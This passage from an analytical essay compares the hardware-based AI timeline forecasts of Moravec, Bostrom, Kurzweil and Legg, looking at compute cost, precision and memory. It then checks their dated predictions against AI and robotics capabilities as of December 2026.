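Supercomputer records also overstate progress per dollar, because the record holders have become more expensive. Bostrom mentions a 1997 order for a machine capable of 3 × 10^12 ops at $94 million. Summit cost about $200 million and Frontier about $600 million. Bostrom's $100 million budget would have bought 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at Summit's price per operation in 2018, and 1.8 × 10^17 at Frontier's in 2022. Even on a fixed budget, 10^17 arrived within his range of dates.

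### Speed per dollar

Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* gives the starting price needed for a fair test of his home computer forecast. In 1999, an Apple iBook laptop cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, or about 310 MIPS per $1,000. In January 2025, Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $1,999. It can do about 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Its price is close to $1,000 in 1997 dollars, so the card meets Moravec's target almost exactly, five years before his deadline.

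Without the inflation adjustment, the improvement from the laptop to the card is a factor of about 170,000, or 17.4 doublings in 25 years, with each doubling taking between 17 and 18 months. Moravec's date of "before 2030" required roughly that pace. The yearly doublings he reported for the 1990s did not continue.

This comparison overstates the trend in two ways. A graphics card needs a computer around it, while the iBook's price included a screen and a keyboard. More importantly, the calculation switches from ordinary processors to graphics cards partway through. Epoch AI found that the speed per dollar of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 doubled only about every two and a half years. The long-run average is faster because it includes a single large gain from the switch. In 2009, Legg had read a paper reporting that graphics cards sped up one type of neural network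 around 100 times, though such comparisons often exaggerated the gain by using poorly tuned code on the ordinary processor. If the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold, it accounts for three to seven of the 17 doublings, and the rest took 22 to 28 months each.

A forecaster who knew only the underlying rate would have been too pessimistic. Moravec's forecast was about right, but he could not have predicted this gain from his chart, and there is no reason to expect a similar one every 20 years.

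Kurzweil's projection was much too high on any reasonable reading. In a 1999 book, he expected a $4,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) to do 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2019. That sum was worth about $6,100 in 2019, enough for a computer with four of Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti cards. Together the cards could do about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per second at 32 bits, 370 times too few, and 4.3 × 10^14 at 16 bits, nearly 50 times too few. His fitted curve is also much too high for 2025. It gives 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000, about 500 times what the RTX 5090 offers at 32 bits and 30 times what it offers at 4 bits.

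Most of this error comes from the doubling time. Kurzweil and Moravec used nearly the same data, but Kurzweil built continued acceleration into his formula, while Moravec allowed ten extra years. Kurzweil's forecast also required 200 times as many operations per second as Moravec's, and at the slower pace that followed, the extra doublings took much longer than he had allowed for.

### Which precision should count

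The RTX 5090 illustrates how far the answer depends on the length of the numbers:

| Number length | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.6 × 10^12 | 60 times too slow |
| 32 bits | 1.05 × 10^14 | Just reached |
| 16 bits | 4.2 × 10^14 | 4 times faster |
| 4 bits | 1.7 × 10^15 | 17 times faster |

Nvidia leaves most 64-bit circuits out of its consumer cards, where they are of little use, so the top row partly reflects a business decision. At 16 bits, the RTX 2080 Ti had already passed 10^14 operations per second in 2018, at a price of $1,000 to $1,200.

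The supercomputer results also depend on numerical precision. TOP500 publishes a separate benchmark in which machines do most of the arithmetic at lower precision and then refine the answer. El Capitan, an American machine, leads this ranking with 16.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 9.2 times its ordinary score. LineShine, which has no special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, gains only a factor of 3.6 and falls to fourth place. Fugaku passed 10^18 FLOP/s on this benchmark in 2020, so by this measure Legg's forecast date would be exactly right.

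Short numbers seem better for comparing computers with a brain. Bostrom assigned 5 bits to each nerve signal, and Moravec assigned one byte (8 bits) to each synapse. Neither described anything that needs 16 decimal digits. Neural networks also tolerate rounding well, which is why companies run them at 16 bits or fewer. Kurzweil said his figures from 2000 onward assumed cheap, specialized neural-network calculations rather than ordinary arithmetic, so a 64-bit standard suits his forecast even less, though his forecast still misses.

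On a stricter reading of Moravec's forecast, home computers fall far short, because he imagined a machine that could run any program at 10^14 ops. He distinguished a machine's general-purpose power from its speed at one task, and rated Deep Blue at only about a thousand MIPS for anything but chess. A graphics card is far more flexible than a chess chip, but it reaches its top speed only when it can do thousands of calculations in parallel. An ordinary home processor with 16 cores, running at 5 billion cycles per second and completing four instructions per cycle in each core, reaches 3.2 × 10^11 ops, about 1/300 of the target. For someone who wants to run neural networks, however, the graphics card's speed is the relevant one.

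### Memory

Moravec also observed that throughout the history of computing, machines had come with about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. Early electronic computers had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations per second, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 had about a trillion of each. He explained the ratio by the time a computer takes to run through its memory once, which is one second at one megabyte per MIPS. The original Macintosh of 1984 had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, and people found it fast but cramped. The last machine with the same processor had four megabytes and was intolerably slow at filling them. Buyers kept the ratio steady by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory.

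By this rule, a machine that performs 10^14 operations per second should have 100 terabytes of memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less, and would run through its memory, in Moravec's sense, in a third of a millisecond. The gap has been widening. The GTX Titan, a $999 card from 2013, had 6 gigabytes and ran at about 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so in twelve years speed grew 23-fold and memory only fivefold. Supercomputers have moved in the same direction, though less far. Frontier has roughly 9 petabytes of memory, about 1/150 of what the rule requires.

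Moravec had mentioned exceptions, including audio and video processors, which had many MIPS per megabyte. Graphics cards come from this family, so when they took over heavy computing, the ratio of MIPS to megabytes in that work rose.

Bostrom used the same rule of thumb, about one byte per operation per second, and concluded that speed would probably be the bottleneck in simulating a brain, so forecasters could ignore memory. For language models, memory is often the bottleneck. A model that uses 10^12 parameters for every token needs about 10^14 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens per second, which one RTX 5090 can supply at 32-bit precision. Storing those parameters at one byte each takes a terabyte, the memory of more than 30 such cards.

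Reading from memory is also slow. The card can fetch about 1.8 trillion bytes per second, so it can do nearly 60 32-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When a language model writes for a single user, it does about two operations with each parameter it reads, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than nine-tenths of the time. The operator can reduce this idle time by serving many users at once and reusing each parameter for all of them. LineShine leads TOP500's HPCG benchmark, which depends heavily on memory access, with 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, one percent of its LINPACK score. No listed machine has yet reached, on HPCG, the 10^17 that Bostrom expected by 2024.

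A home computer that fully meets Moravec's rule is therefore a long way off. The rule may overstate how much memory is needed, though, since language models do a great deal with a hundredth as much.

### Where the extra speed came from

Moravec expected established chip-making methods to last about another decade, and after that he looked to single-electron transistors and quantum dots. Ordinary transistors depend on a smooth flow of many electrons, so they work less well when they become very small. The new devices would use the interference of electron waves and improve as they shrank. In 1998 they mostly worked only near absolute zero, but Moravec calculated that at about 0.01 micrometers they would work at room temperature, with a thousand times the density of existing circuits and possibly a thousand times the speed. He thought they would begin to replace ordinary transistors within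 a decade or so. They did not, and today's computer chips still use silicon transistors.

Kurzweil thought Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would replace it. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers beside AI processors, but the processors are still mostly flat and made of silicon.

Bostrom's list was more ordinary, and more of it came true. He mentioned extreme ultraviolet light for printing finer details, which chip makers brought into mass production around 2019, and 300-millimeter wafers, which are now standard. He also pointed out that brain-like computation splits easily into parallel parts, so a large number of moderately fast processors would be enough. In 2000 he added that Blue Gene would get its power from using many processors rather than much faster ones.

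Parallel computing became necessary because of heat. In Kurzweil's account of the earlier method, engineers fitted twice as many transistors onto a chip every two years. The smaller circuits also ran twice as fast, so total computing power quadrupled, which is the same as doubling every year. In the mid-2000s chips became too hot to run much faster. Intel was selling processors at 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004, and the fastest desktop chips twenty years later reached only about 6 billion. Without the earlier gains in speed, rising transistor counts alone double computing power every two years, which is close to the pace of the supercomputer record since 2012. Supercomputers kept improving at the earlier pace for a few years longer than single chips because their builders could add more processors. The engineers whose warnings Moravec dismissed in 1998 had correctly listed heat among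 their worries.

Legg explained the way around the problem in a reply to a reader in 2009. The energy a processor uses rises with the square of its frequency, so running cores at a tenth of the speed lets a designer use 100 times as many for the same energy and get ten times the work done. He saw that graphics processors were moving toward this design, and that the brain, with its slow neurons, takes it much further. The RTX 5090 has 21,760 small arithmetic units, each doing two operations per cycle at 2.4 billion cycles per second, for a total of about 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second.

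In 1991 Moravec listed neural nets and massive parallelism among the well-publicized fads of the 1980s, and expected the first general-purpose robots to run on perhaps ten conventional processors. But in the same passage he observed that the vision and speech programs that worked relied on huge amounts of numerical calculation. He noted that they could run faster with add-on array processors, which apply one operation to a long stream of numbers, much as a modern graphics card does.

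Much of the remaining gain came from using shorter numbers. The area of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so if the numbers are half as long, a designer can fit about four times as many multipliers into the same area. Each number also takes half as long to fetch from memory. Kurzweil came closest to anticipating this. He assumed that neural-network calculations would cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones, which he counted as about six years of progress, but he expected the largest savings to come from analog electronics, whereas Nvidia got its gains from digital circuits that use shorter numbers.

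## From available hardware to a date for human-level AI

To turn a hardware date into an AI date, a forecaster must also assume that someone will use a computer that fast for AI and that the software will be ready by some year. The four forecasters disagreed about both assumptions, and Moravec changed his mind more than once about who would pay for the machine.

### Moravec's changing dates

Moravec first wrote up his argument in 1974, with a chart of transistor prices. A transistor's price had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, halving every 18 months. Intel was by then making a computer on a single chip, and Moravec thought that a million such chips wired together might supply the 10^12 ops he believed the brain needed. He thought engineers could build this machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon program,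 and that programmers could develop their algorithms on it as it grew.

Moravec made a version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), which the science fiction magazine *Analog* bought. He expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", meaning the 1980s. His case for the software rested largely on evolution. Intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses and squid, in birds and in mammals, and he argued that if natural selection can find a design by trial and error, engineers should not find it impossibly difficult. He added that culture evolves much faster than genes do. He also expected programs to help produce their successors, because faster machines would let researchers run better programming tools and use those to build still better ones. These are reasonable grounds for thinking AI is possible, but they don't help much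 with predicting a date, because neither the evolutionary argument nor the one about programming tools includes a rate of progress.

No government started an Apollo project for AI. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled that he then changed his forecast to twenty years, on a multimillion-dollar computer, but AI groups were meanwhile switching to smaller machines. By the mid-1980s, even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely to him. For *Mind Children* (Moravec 1988), he instead estimated when a personal computer would be fast enough. By his own later account, he put humanlike performance forty years away, on a $10,000 machine.

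Moravec's date had moved from the late 1980s to about 2028, mostly because he had become much more pessimistic about funding. Cutting the budget from, say, $3 billion to $10,000 means waiting for speed per dollar to rise 300,000-fold, which takes about 18 doublings, or 27 years at 18 months each. Raising the brain estimate from 10^12 to 10^13 ops adds only five more years.

In 1998 he again put humanlike performance forty years away, this time on a $1,000 computer. His predicted date was now ten years later than the one he gave in 1988. He said this was because the task looked slightly harder than before, and faster growth in computing power had made up for only part of the difference.

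### Why the machine had to be cheap

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and he thought their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. He could have forecast human-level AI for 2008 based on hardware alone, but he didn't because he expected the owners of such machines to keep them for work that people cannot do at all. He reasoned that a humanlike machine would have to cost less than the people it competed with, which he thought would require a robot "brain" priced at about $1,000.

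Moravec's own article contains a counterexample. For decades, chess programs had run on some of the fastest computers because IBM and other manufacturers wanted the publicity. Moravec noted that programs for oil exploration and intelligence gathering also ran regularly on the largest machines, because their results were so valuable. If a company would lend a supercomputer for chess, it might also lend one for a promising attempt at general intelligence.

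The $1,000 rule also suits mass-produced robots better than the research behind them. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, pointed out that once the first human-level AI exists, copying its software costs almost nothing. The expected earnings from later copies could therefore justify a very expensive first machine, even if most copies had to wait for cheaper hardware.

### From hardware in the 2020s to robots in 2040

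Moravec expected 10^14 ops in home computers before 2030, but he did not expect machines to match people at everything by then. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers slowly flood. The lowlands, arithmetic and rote memorization, were already under water, and the flood had reached the foothills, where he put chess and theorem proving. He thought it would cover the peaks, which were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, "within another half century", or by about 2048. His latest date is therefore partly a date for physical skill. Much intellectual work is lower in this landscape, so computers should match people at it sooner, though he gave no separate year for it.

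His other dates from the 1990s are somewhat earlier. According to the headline of a 1995 interview in *Wired*, recorded by Elon University, robots would be as smart as people by 2040. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted human-level machines by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050. In a magazine article from the same year, he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040, although according to the line under the headline, robots would only start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The text is the better guide to his view, since editors usually write the headlines.

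He arrived at 2040 by imagining four generations of robot, each lasting about a decade. The first would appear around 2010 with the mind of a lizard and 5,000 MIPS. Mouselike robots would need 100,000 MIPS, monkeylike ones 5 million and humanlike ones 100 million. Going from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS in thirty years takes 14.3 doublings, or one every 25 months, about half the pace he reported for the 1990s. He said he set the schedule by matching each animal's brain to the growth of computing power. The gap of about ten years between his hardware date and his AI date therefore seems to come from assuming slower growth in computing, and the schedule has no separate allowance for writing the software.

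Moravec said this timetable was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run", but he gave no range or probability for it. He did say that his assumption that greater computing power leads to human-level abilities would be wrong if robots had enough power to match a whole brain and still lacked some human or animal skill.

### Did *Mind Children* predict AI for 2010?

Some later writers credit Moravec with a much earlier date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who rejects this way of forecasting, opens the imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) with a character called Moravec, who presents *Mind Children* and projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". The character reasons that supercomputers will reach 10^13 ops by then and that this is enough to match the brain. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander repeated as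 fact that Moravec had predicted human-level AI by 2010.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that this was "uncharitable and most likely based on a misreading". He traced the likely misreading to a sentence in the book about the 10^13 ops that Moravec thought necessary. If the trend held, Moravec wrote, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. Both dates are for hardware. Christiano read the surrounding text as meaning that Moravec expected transformative effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars.

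Another commenter, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, noted that Moravec's 1998 article predicts only cheap hardware in the 2020s, and treats it as something researchers need before the real work can start. Yudkowsky replied that the article might be an updated version of the argument, written after ten years had made the earlier prediction look less likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed the book to check a claim that page 68 predicts human-level machines by 2028. He found a prediction that a personal computer would have human-equivalent power in 40 years. Two pages later, Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

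The remaining evidence also supports a date of 2028 or later. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted the opening sentence of *Mind Children*, in which Moravec expects robots with human intelligence to be "common within fifty years", or by 2038. A catalogue description of the book puts human equivalence within forty years, and Moravec gave the same figure in his 1998 preface. In 2004 he recalled that he had stopped expecting an AI supercomputer before he wrote the book, and only a supercomputer could have met a 2010 date.

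So 2010 was when Moravec expected powerful enough hardware to exist, in a machine he did not expect anyone to use for AI. Yudkowsky's character is wrong to present it as a date for AI. Yudkowsky also dated the first supercomputer with 10^13 ops to 2008, which is at least five years too late. It is less clear whether Moravec's forty-year date was for a complete thinking machine or only for its processor. Kokotajlo read it as a date for the processor, but Moravec's preface refers to "humanlike performance".

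Moravec may not have seen much difference between predicting sufficient hardware and predicting human-level AI, because he expected programs to keep pace with hardware. It is therefore understandable that he has been misread as predicting human-level AI by 2010, since he thought AI mainly lacked computing power and expected a supercomputer to have enough of it by then. He named a later year because he thought the supercomputer would cost too much.

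### Bostrom's guess about neuroscience

Bostrom expected leading AI labs to have the necessary computing power within ten years of the first supercomputer to reach it, or sooner if funders came to appreciate what AI could do. He did not think AI had to wait for home computers to become that powerful. Adding the full ten years to his hardware dates gives 2014 to 2018 for the low brain estimate and 2025 to 2034 for the high one. The last of these years is close to the end of the century's first third, the period for which he made his case for superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

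He looked to neuroscience for the software. Programmers would copy the brain's learning rules and initial structure, then let the machine learn as a child does. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, would be enough, because it seemed to scale badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks many millions of times larger. His estimate of how long neuroscientists would need was "a wild guess: something like fifteen years", which gave 2012. He supported it by noting that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that better instruments were on the way.

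He had firmer evidence that the brain's initial structure might be fairly simple. Researchers had rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and the area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one part of the cortex can learn another part's job, evolution probably did not wire each function separately, and neuroscientists have less to discover. This evidence makes the task look smaller, but it doesn't show how many years it will take.

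In his 2000 article, Bostrom was more cautious. He assumed that computing power would double only every two years, and started from the 10^15 ops that IBM planned to reach in 2005. Reaching 10^17 takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years, so he expected the fastest computer to get there before 2019. AI researchers might have to wait a few years longer. He still claimed only that human-level AI might well appear within fifty years, which left about three decades for the software. He also thought the first such system would resemble a toddler and would need teaching to reach adult abilities.

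Bostrom updated his original article with four postscripts. In October 1998 he reported that IBM would deliver a machine with 10^13 ops in 2000 for $85 million, which was on trend or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he noted that software progress was harder to quantify than hardware progress. By October 2005 a supercomputer had passed the lower of his two estimates of the brain's computing power, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

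The 2005 postscript also discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate 10,000 neurons of the cortex in fine detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, 200 times his upper estimate. With his doubling times of 12 and 18 months, the fastest computer would reach that speed between about 2022 and 2030. If AI required copying the brain in such detail, much of the time he had allowed for software would pass before the hardware was available.

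In the last postscript to his 1998 article, from March 2008, Bostrom said he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that there was also a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. He presented this as a clarification, so he may never have thought that its arrival by then was more likely than not. Scoring the article as a firm prediction for 2033 therefore overstates his confidence in the date.

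### Kurzweil's scans of the brain

Kurzweil also relied on neuroscience, but he thought he could extrapolate its progress. He expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. They would scan it in ever finer detail, work out what each region computes and write programs that do the same. He argued that the resolution, speed and price of brain scanning were improving exponentially, much as computers were, and concluded that the reverse-engineering would be largely complete by 2029.

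Better scanners give researchers more data about the brain's structure, but researchers must still work out what that structure does. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg, who shared much of Kurzweil's optimism, wrote that detailed wiring information "by itself is not all that enlightening". Researchers have failed to turn the wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* into a faithful simulation, which supports his claim.

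Kurzweil defined success more specifically than the others did. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge holding typed conversations with a person and a machine could not reliably tell which was which. He kept this date from his 1999 book onward, while his date for affordable brain-equivalent hardware moved from 2019 to 2023 and then back to about 2020, so the time left for software varied between six and ten years. If the hardware calculation had determined the AI date, that date should have moved too.

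### Legg's distribution

Legg was the only one of the four to give a full probability distribution. At the end of 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he named 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The mean is later than the most likely year because he allowed more room for delay than for early success.

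Legg had no brain estimate, so he could not get these dates from his supercomputer graph. His main evidence was about algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner uses rewards to improve its choices, and experts told him they would understand the brain's version within ten years. He thought neuroscientists studying the cortex would be of little use to AI for at least five years, but he guessed that machine-learning researchers would build a substitute for the cortex within ten, using methods such as deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network.

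Legg had set out a similar scenario in a London talk two months earlier. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would run at 10^15 FLOP/s, researchers would have powerful algorithms of the deep-belief type, and they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then be working on brainlike AI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. Moravec had assumed that no one would use a supercomputer for AI, but Legg thought early success would be enough to change that.

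Only one of the three assumptions is about hardware, and Wood did not think it particularly contentious. Legg had also chosen his most likely year before he had much of the evidence. He wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, and what he learned about neuroscience during 2009 did not change his estimate. His date is therefore closer to a judgment-based forecast than to a hardware-based one.

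In the comments on Legg's post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, questioned putting 90% probability on an 18-year window. He doubted that other people with similar knowledge would give such tightly clustered dates. If they didn't, he argued, Legg needed to explain why they disagreed before being so confident. He cited Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist with strong expertise in AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly with Legg.

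Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed theoretical neuroscience, AI design and the growth of computing had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted selection bias was quite likely. He thought cognitive science was unlikely to help AI much, but acknowledged he hadn't had much exposure to it. The two men were arguing about whose judgment to trust, which better data on computer speeds would not have settled.

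### The dates side by side

| Forecaster | Brain estimate | Machine and budget | Hardware date | AI date | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 ops | A million linked processors, a few billion dollars | About 1988 | Perhaps the 1980s | Depends on a crash program |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 ops | $10 million supercomputer; $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010; by 2030 | About 2028; common by 2038 | Hardware dates hold only if the trend continues |
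| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 ops | $1,000 home computer | Before 2030 | About 2040; last abilities by about 2048 | Probably too bold at first and too timid later |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 ops | Fastest supercomputer; AI labs up to ten years later | 2004 to 2008, or 2015 to 2024 | A case for superintelligence by 2033 | Under 50% by 2033 (added in 2008) |
| Kurzweil, 2001 to 2008 | 10^16 to 2 × 10^16 ops | $1,000 computer | 2020 to 2023 | 2029 | A thousandfold error in the brain estimate adds nine years |
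| Legg, 2009 | None | Fastest supercomputer | None, but 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 | 2025 most likely, mean 2028 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 |

In forecasts from 1988 onward, the AI dates vary less than the assumptions behind them. The brain estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000 and the hardware dates range from 2004 to 2030, but the main AI dates all fall between 2025 and about 2040. Forecasters who expected the hardware earlier left more time for everything else AI would need. Bostrom's earliest hardware date is 29 years before the end of the period he wrote about, while Kurzweil left six to ten years and Moravec about ten. The similar AI dates are therefore weak evidence that the hardware method gives a consistent answer.

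The forecasters also predicted dates for different achievements. Moravec's robots have to move around, handle objects and deal with people, while Kurzweil's computer only has to hold a convincing typed conversation. Bostrom's date of 2033 is for AI far beyond the human level, though he expected this to follow soon after human-level AI. Legg left "roughly human level" undefined, and predicted that when AI reached it, skeptics would deny that it had.

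## How the dated claims stand in December 2026

The four forecasters' dates for human-level AI run from the 1980s to the 2040s, and the dates for some of their shorter-term claims have passed. Whether the forecasts were right depends a great deal on which abilities one counts, because AI now beats most specialists at some kinds of intellectual work and still fails at a few things that almost anyone can do.

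### What AI can do now

AI's most striking results are in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An independent group confirmed the proof with several checking programs the day after the announcement. OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 more results at once in October.

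People still took part in this work. A leading mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were pursuing a rival Navier-Stokes proof. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), they built on a program that two other mathematicians had started.

Paid work is a better test of breadth. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, which came out in November 2026. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Fable 5.2 also completes 51.4% of the tasks in a test of business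 workflows and 49.1% in a test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept its code.

The best model still fails on nearly six in ten projects that a freelancer could deliver over the internet. These failures don't come from an inability to work for long stretches. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours.

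Models also make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. The exam includes only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so mistakes are more common on it than in ordinary use.

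Counting objects in pictures is especially hard for models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best model got only 27.5% of the counting questions right. Models do better than people on some other visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 85.6% of the questions about whether objects lay within a given distance right, while people got 71.3% right, although the model and the people were given different subsets of the questions.

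Robots are further behind. No robot can reliably do the laundry from start to finish, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). But at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Sprinting is easier for a robot because a running track is predictable, whereas a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

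According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. In one sign of progress, a robot from the startup Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had never practiced.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how good the robots are. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warned that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, and that people have no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try for themselves. Sales are low but growing fast. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. The software may also be about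 to improve quickly, since Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling simulated robots, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

### Which dates have passed

| Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Human equivalence perhaps in the 1980s | Passed and wrong, though the crash program it assumed never happened |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Neuroscience supplies the software by about 2012 | Passed and wrong |
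| Legg, 2011 | "Proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 | Passed, a near miss |
| Legg, 2009 | 2025 most likely, mean 2028 | Most likely year passed, the rest open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Humanlike performance about 2028, common by 2038 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A case for superintelligence by 2033 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | About 2040, last abilities by about 2048 | Open |

No machine can yet do the full range of human intellectual work, since the best models still fail at many freelance projects and simple visual questions. This may soon change, because the Remote Labor Index score more than doubled from one version of Claude Fable to the next.

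Other definitions of human-level AI give different results:

| What counts as human-level AI | Has it arrived? | What this does to the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| A short typed conversation that passes for a person's | Yes, by 2025 | Kurzweil's 2029 was about four years too late |
| Good answers to most hard written questions | Yes, by 2026 | Legg's 2025 was about right, and Moravec's 2040 much too late |
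| Roughly the full range of intellectual work | Not yet | Legg's most likely year was too early, and the later dates are open |
| Physical work as well | Not yet | Moravec's 2040s look the most realistic |
| Better than the best people in practically every field | Not yet | Bostrom's 2033 is open |

The second row is based partly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. With tools such as web search, Fable 5.2 answers 74.2% of them correctly. Someone could reasonably call this human-level AI, since no single person could do as well across so many subjects. But the score on freelance projects is much lower, because most intellectual jobs involve more than answering questions.

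Legg's forecast could still hold even though his most likely year, 2025, has passed. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the late side. If the curve starts at the end of 2009, peaks in 2025 and has a mean of 2028, about half of the probability falls before the end of 2026. On this reading, Legg would have been only mildly surprised that human-level AI does not exist today.

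He was less consistent about how late human-level AI might arrive. In 2009 he had put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no disaster halted progress. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because the 2009 one leaves only about 5% for the years after 2036 and the 2011 one leaves at least 10% for the years after 2050. If human-level AI arrives in the 2040s, the 2011 forecast will look much better.

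### Legg's proto-AGI

On the last day of 2011, Legg added a nearer target to his forecast. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence, within eight years. This claim is easier to check than most because he listed the abilities the system would have and said that it should essentially learn them all instead of relying on preprogrammed rules.

| Ability | Learned systems at the end of 2019 | Met? |
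|---|---|---|
| Basic vision | Neural networks that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as people did | Yes |
| Basic sound processing | Speech recognition in phones and smart speakers | Yes |
| Basic movement control | OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube | Yes, for one task |
| Basic language | GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs | Yes |
| A range of simple problems, including novel ones | DeepMind's MuZero, which learned chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules | Partly |
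| All of these in one system | None | No |

The robot hand was less general than it looked, because it learned how to move the cube but relied on a conventional program to work out which moves would solve it. MuZero used one method for all its games but trained a separate network for each, so training on one game did not help it play another.

AI systems were weakest on novel problems. In November 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. The winner of the first public contest, held in 2020, solved only about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a hand-written search program, and learned systems did worse.

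Legg predicted one system with all of these abilities, so his prediction did not come true on time. DeepMind came close in 2022 with Gato, a single neural network that could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm, but did not process sound. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics came closer to the full list by adding robot control to a model that already handled text, images and sound.

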